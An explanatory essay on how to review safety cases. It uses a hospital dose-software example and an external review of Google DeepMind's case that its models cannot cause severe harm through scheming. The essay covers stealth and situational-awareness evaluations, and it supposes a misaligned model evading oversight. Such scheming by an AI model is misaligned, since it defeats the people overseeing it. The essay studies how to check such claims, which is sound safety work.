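Before the medical director approves the dose software, the hospital asks a pharmacist from another hospital to review the safety case. She has two weeks and can't repeat the tests, but she can check whether each claim is definite enough to be wrong, and whether the claims at the bottom are enough to establish the one at the top.

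*LLMs as Judges* (Yu, Sivakumar and colleagues, 2025) describes a four-stage review that Kelly proposed in 2007 and the GSN standard now uses. The reviewer first works out what the argument is, then checks the notation, checks whether the author has said enough for anyone to judge the argument, and only then criticises it. A reviewer who skips the third stage will probably read her own meaning into a vague claim and review that instead.

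For the level of detail in claims, the visiting pharmacist can use five steps:

1. Read the top-level claim with its context and acceptance criteria, and write down an event that would make it false.
2. Choose several paths from the top-level claim down to the evidence, and read every claim on them.
3. At each leaf, write down a result that would refute the claim before opening the test report.
4. At each argument step, assume that all the subclaims are true and look for a situation in which the claim above is still false.
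5. Record every doubt as a defeater, attached to the claim or step it concerns.

The reviewer easily finds an event that would make the top-level claim false: four harmful wrong doses in 200,000 proposals. She then looks for harm that the criteria don't count. The safety committee defines a wrong dose as one outside the range in the hospital's dosing guide. Her first defeater is that the guide's range may be too high for some medicine, in which case a "right" dose could harm a patient without affecting the result.

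A reviewer probably can't read every path through the case. She should read the ones where a false claim would do the most harm, and pick others at random so that the author can't guess which. A random sample shows roughly how common a fault is, but it can miss every instance. If 6 of a case's 60 leaf claims are too vague for anyone to refute, a random sample of 10 leaf claims has about a 32% chance of missing all 6, and a sample of 20 has about an 8% chance.

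If a reviewer can't think of a result that would refute a leaf claim, the claim usually lacks a detail it should specify, such as the threshold or the period.

For the fourth step, she assumes that the software rarely proposes a harmful dose and that pharmacists catch nearly all of those. Neither subclaim covers a nurse giving Mrs Green the dose that the software proposed for Mr Brown. The author could reply that the context defines the system in a way that excludes nurses. But the committee derived its limit from records of past errors. If those records include mix-ups between patients and the count for the new system doesn't, the software will look safer than it is.

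### Signs of each fault

An undefined term is the most common sign of a vague claim and the easiest to overlook, because readers fill in a meaning without noticing. Two reviewers can test a term by separately writing down one event that it barely covers and one that it barely excludes. If their answers conflict, the author needs to define the term.

Different departments may also use a word differently. Barrett and colleagues suggest asking whether terms have specialised meanings in different fields. For example, the hospital's case might include the claim "No serious incidents occurred during the trial" and support it with a log from the IT helpdesk. The helpdesk uses "incident" to mean something like a crashed screen, but the medical director would assume the claim was about patients.

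Another sign is evidence that would be just as likely if the claim were false. Suppose the claim is "Pharmacists know how to check the software's proposals", and the evidence is a list showing that 38 of 40 pharmacists attended a training course. The list would look the same if the course had taught them nothing. The author needs to test what the pharmacists can do, or claim only that they attended.

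Splitting claims too finely often looks careful. The visiting pharmacist finds 36 leaf claims, each stating that one field on the software's screen shows the correct unit. One claim would be enough, because all 36 rest on the same test and the hospital would respond to any failure by asking the supplier to fix the screen. While counting them, she notices that no claim covers whether the screen shows the right patient. A long list can make such a gap harder to see, and each extra leaf claim adds to the total doubt.

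Large size is also a warning sign. Yu and colleagues cite the safety case for an air traffic control system, which can run to more than 500 pages and refer to nearly 400 supporting documents. A reviewer who spent half a day on each document would need about 200 working days. They also report Kelly's warning that reviewers of such cases have to do "industrial archaeology" to find the argument. Reviewers may then comment mainly on the presentation instead of the reasoning.

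A long case isn't necessarily too finely split, since a complicated system may need many claims. A reviewer can use the author's own rule for when to split a claim to decide which neighbouring claims to merge.

### Recording doubts as defeaters

Reviewers often can't say at first exactly what is wrong. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation In Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) lets reviewers attach a doubt as vague as "I think there is something wrong here" to any part of a case. Somebody later has to investigate the doubt and either dismiss it or make it a specific objection.

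Until then, the doubted part counts as unsupported, and so does every claim that depends on it, up to the top-level claim. The author therefore can't call the case complete while a doubt is open. An investigation can end in three ways, and the visiting pharmacist's log has an example of each.

| Where the doubt is | The doubt | What the investigation finds | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| The step from the two error rates to the committee's limit | Nurses may give a dose to the wrong patient | The old records list such mix-ups separately, so the committee's limit already leaves them out | Refuted, and the author adds a note to the context |
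| "Pharmacists know how to check the software's proposals" | The attendance list doesn't show what they learned | Nobody tested them after the course | Confirmed, so the hospital tests them and replaces the evidence |
| "Wrong dose" in the acceptance criteria | The dosing guide may contain mistakes | Specialists have checked the guide for all but a few rarely used medicines | Accepted as a small remaining risk, with the director's signature |

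A confirmed defeater may reveal a fault in the system as well as in the case. For instance, if the pharmacists fail their test, the hospital has to retrain them before it uses the software.

A defeater needs a reason. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that if a reviewer writes only "This claim is false" and the author replies "No, it isn't", they have settled nothing. They suggest that an answer to a defeater should usually dispute something in the reasoning behind it. They also recommend keeping resolved defeaters in the case as commentary, because later reviewers are likely to have similar doubts.

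Their software treats every argument step and piece of evidence as sound unless somebody has attached a defeater. They prefer this to tick boxes because a defeater records why something is unsound. But a part nobody has read looks the same as one a reviewer has checked carefully, so a reviewer who samples paths should list the ones she read.

Doubts about definitions near the top of the case need special care. In the software, doubt about a claim spreads only to the claims above it. But Bloomfield and colleagues note that if the definition just below the top-level claim is wrong, the whole case may be establishing the wrong thing. Even if the claims underneath are all true and well supported, the author might have to replace most of them.

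### The review of Google DeepMind's scheming case

*Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) describes a review of the published case by six people, who each spent about a day a week on it for three months. The reviewers first read the case separately and listed their concerns, so that nobody would just adopt a colleague's opinion. They then divided up the work of checking the logic, definitions and evidence.

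Google DeepMind's top-level claim is that a model "could not cause severe harm even if it was misaligned". Write *H* for the model being able to cause severe harm, *S* for the model having stealth at the level of the best humans, and *A* for it having basic situational awareness, meaning enough knowledge of what it is and of the setting it is running in. The argument is then

H → (S and A)

not S, or not A

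therefore, not H

This reasoning is valid. Most of the problems with the wording concern what *H*, *S* and *A* stand for.

Google DeepMind's paper gives examples of severe harm but no threshold. A separate paper from the company describes severe harms as incidents that "significantly harm humanity" and deliberately leaves the exact threshold to society. It counts a catastrophe that permanently destroys humanity as severe but not a self-driving car crash, and nearly every accident that a safety team would worry about lies between those two.

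The reviewers couldn't continue without a definition, so they wrote their own, which covers any single incident that causes losses above $1 billion, more than 100 deaths or thousands of casualties. They based it on two official scales. By their account, New York's RAISE Act counts death or severe injury to more than 50 people as catastrophic, while severe harm on a British government scale starts at 101 deaths, so an accident that killed 60 people would meet only the New York threshold.

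The choice of threshold also affects which facts can refute the case. One of Google DeepMind's supporting claims is that humans under default oversight can't cause severe harm. The reviewers offer two counterexamples. In 2012, a faulty software release at the trading firm Knight Capital caused losses of more than $460 million in 45 minutes. In 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed 8.5 million Windows computers and cost an estimated $2 billion or more in the UK alone. Only the CrowdStrike accident was severe by the reviewers' definition.

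Both examples were accidents, but they count against the claim as worded because it covers any harm that humans could cause. If the claim included the word "deliberately", neither example would refute it. Google DeepMind may well have meant that, since scheming is deliberate, but a reviewer has to judge the claim as written.

The top-level claim is similarly mismatched with the paper's text, which mostly discusses severe harm "via scheming". The claim has no such limit, so it also seems to cover mistakes and misuse by people. The reviewers understood that Google DeepMind chose the broad wording on purpose, because it expected oversight to prevent severe harm whatever the cause. If so, the case needs an argument about the other causes. The abstract also calls the models "almost certainly incapable" of such harm, which is weaker than "could not".

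"Internal deployment" is another ambiguous term. It could mean use within Google DeepMind or throughout Google, which has about 185,000 employees and runs Search, Android and Gmail. Evidence that is good enough for use within Google DeepMind may be far too weak for use throughout Google.

### Why "basic situational awareness" couldn't settle the claim

The review listed "basic situational awareness" among the undefined terms. In the RobotCorp case, Barrett and colleagues found the term too loose to test and warned that it lets evaluators construct or interpret tests "towards a desired conclusion". They don't accuse Google DeepMind of doing so, but even an honest evaluator can't show that tests of such a loose term were fair.

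Google DeepMind describes situational awareness as having three parts: knowing facts about language models and how companies deploy them, being able to use those facts, and looking for new information. Its evaluations include 11 tests of this ability. The reviewers found that nine of them follow the same pattern, in which the model has to notice that it can't finish a task without changing a configuration file. They estimated that the 11 tests amount to about three distinct ones.

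This branch has both faults. Its claim is too vague for any result to refute, and its evidence is split into 11 pieces that look more varied than they are. A clear definition would have exposed the second fault, because the author would have had to assign each test to one of the three parts and would have seen how many tests measured the same thing.

The reviewers also rated how strongly the test results support each claim. They used words, from "strong confirmation" to "disconfirmation", because they considered numbers too subjective.

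| Claim about Gemini 2.5 Pro | Support from the tests |
|---|---|
| It doesn't reliably show the specific behaviours that the awareness tests measure | Moderate |
| It lacks the basic situational awareness that would matter in real use | Weak |
| It doesn't reliably show top human-level stealth on these tasks | Moderate |
| It lacks the top human-level stealth that would matter in real use | Weak |

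The claims that the case depends on have the weak ratings. A model might fail an awareness test because it gives up too early or uses its tools badly, so a failure is only slightly more likely if the model lacks awareness than if it has it. The two people who did this analysis found it useful for thinking about the evidence but didn't find the ratings directly useful.

Evidence labels can also describe more evidence than the documents contain. Google DeepMind labels the evidence for its claim about humans under oversight "threat modelling and examples". The reviewers looked for these and found only a short paragraph comparing AI systems with employees. A reviewer who reads only the diagram would miss this, so reviewers have to follow at least some paths down to the documents.

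RobotCorp's team replaced the vague term "severe harm" with numerical limits but never defined "basic situational awareness", which is also vague. Of the 18 defeaters in its list, 11 concern the branch about what the model is unable to do, and the team expects to delete that branch from any future version. One of the 11 is the missing definition. The team rated it as only moderately serious because an author could supply a definition, though doing so wouldn't have answered the other ten.

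### How much the review shows

Many of the problems were obvious on the first reading, at least once the team combined its notes. More experienced members spotted more of them. The reviewers say that if they had worked more closely with the developer, they could have rejected the case quickly and asked for the missing information. They had little contact with Google DeepMind, so they spent part of the three months filling the gaps themselves.

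This is a reason to check definitions first. If the visiting pharmacist can't tell what the top-level claim means, she should return the case on the first day. Authors can save everybody time by stating next to each claim what evidence would overturn it, as *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* recommends.

The review covers one case, and no second team reviewed that case by another method, so it can't show that this procedure finds more faults than an experienced reader would. Some of the faults it found are departures from the CAE rules, and Bloomfield helped develop the version of CAE that the team applied. For example, Google DeepMind attached evidence directly to claims without a separate argument. GSN allows this, so on its own it is weak evidence that the case is unsound.

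The reviewers also judged the case by the standard for deciding whether to deploy a model, although they couldn't tell whether Google DeepMind had used it for such a decision or had written it as research. A research sketch can reasonably leave "severe harm" undefined, provided that nobody later cites it as proof that a model is safe.

### Whether frontier AI cases have the wrong foundations

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) argues that the problems go deeper than wording. It points out that AI researchers justify using safety cases by citing the record of their use in industries like aviation and nuclear power. That justification fails if the researchers don't also adopt the methods behind the record.

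Feakins and colleagues' main complaint is about timing. In established industries, engineers start the safety case at the beginning of development and maintain it until they retire the system. Many frontier AI cases instead wait until a model is finished, then argue that tests found nothing dangerous. They contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions engineers made throughout development. Engineers also test the engines, but a good test result is only one part of the argument.

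They warn that cases written late can become "paper safety", documents that only rubber-stamp a decision. A reviewer can look for this by comparing dates. The hospital's committee issued its acceptance criteria in February 2026. If the trial results came before that, the visiting pharmacist should ask whether the committee chose a limit that the software had already met.

Feakins and colleagues also criticise individual claims. In the cyber template by Goemans and colleagues, they find that the claim "This AI System poses no risk of novel Cyberattack" rests on evidence with no supporting argument. A leaf claim may rest directly on evidence, but this one is far too broad to be a leaf. No set of test results could show that there is no risk, and any new kind of attack would refute the claim.

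Feakins and colleagues also object to splitting a case by stage, as some researchers have proposed with a separate "pretraining safety case". They argue that this breaks up decisions that affect one another and loses the view of the system as a whole. The danger is real, since a developer might, for example, choose training data that makes a model harder to monitor years later, and neither stage's case would have to mention it. But a single case for everything would be very large, and the developer has to decide about training long before it knows how customers will use the model. Separate cases seem workable if contracts connect them, as they do the modules of a single case.

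Their criticism comes from reading the published research. They don't show that developers who write cases from the start of development have fewer accidents. Much of that research consists of sketches with parts openly left blank, and OpenAI still described full safety cases as an aspiration in September 2026. The field has hardly produced a finished case, so it may be too early to say that it has rejected the older methods. The vague wording they criticize is harder to excuse, because defining "severe harm" or narrowing "no risk" requires no new science.

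By contrast, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt thinks that safety cases harm people's reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence, according to Feakins and colleagues. They reply that a proper safety case is a way of collecting evidence about risks throughout development. Both sides want to avoid a document that starts from its conclusion. However, without stated claims, readers would have to guess what each test was supposed to show, which is the problem assurance cases were meant to solve.

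### When nobody can hold the case together

Each reviewer might approve their own part of a large case while nobody understands the whole. Barrett and colleagues propose that the decision-maker write a short statement of what they understand. For each part of the case, the decision-maker would state whether they could defend it themselves or are relying on somebody else, and why they trust that person. They would also list what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it.

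The hospital's medical director might write that she doesn't know how model 7 calculates a dose. This gap doesn't matter, because her decision depends only on how often the model's doses are harmful. She might also write that she doesn't see why a test with planted errors shows how pharmacists will handle real ones. The limit of 1 in 100,000 depends on that inference, so she has to learn the reason for it, find somebody whose judgement she can justify relying on, or refuse approval.

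Barrett and colleagues also suggest testing the decision-maker's understanding. Somebody could ask the director, without the documents in front of her, what would happen to the case if pharmacists missed twice as many errors. If neither she nor her advisers can answer, the case is too complicated to support a decision, however good its leaves are. Nobody has yet tried these tests on a real decision-maker, but preparing the statements was enough to make members of the trial team admit to gaps in their understanding of a case they had worked on.

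AI could do some of the reading. Yu and colleagues turned established review criteria into formal rules, then used the rules to write instructions for four language models (GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash) to review assurance cases from healthcare, the car industry and computing. They scored the reviews for coherence, usefulness and informativeness, and sorted the models' strengths and mistakes by topic.

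Most of the models did fairly well. DeepSeek-R1 did best, followed by GPT-4.1. But the models sometimes made things up, and some of their comments were too generic to help an author. Yu and colleagues conclude that people still have to refine the reviews.

All four models are old by 2026 standards, so newer ones may make fewer of these mistakes. How many faults a model misses matters more, because it can write a coherent and informative review and still miss the one term that nobody defined. The hospital could measure this the way it tests its pharmacists. It could take a case that experts have already checked, delete the thresholds from ten claims, remove one necessary subclaim from each of ten steps, and count how many of the 20 faults the model finds and how many false alarms it raises. Human reviewers could take the same test.

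A model that finds most of the planted faults would be useful for a first review, especially for catching undefined terms and missing thresholds. It would do less to help the director understand the case. Barrett and colleagues worry that AI-written safety documents can look coherent even when no person understands them, and approval by a second AI wouldn't change that. They suggest, among other exercises, giving the decision-maker a plausible AI-written argument with a logical flaw to see whether they notice it.
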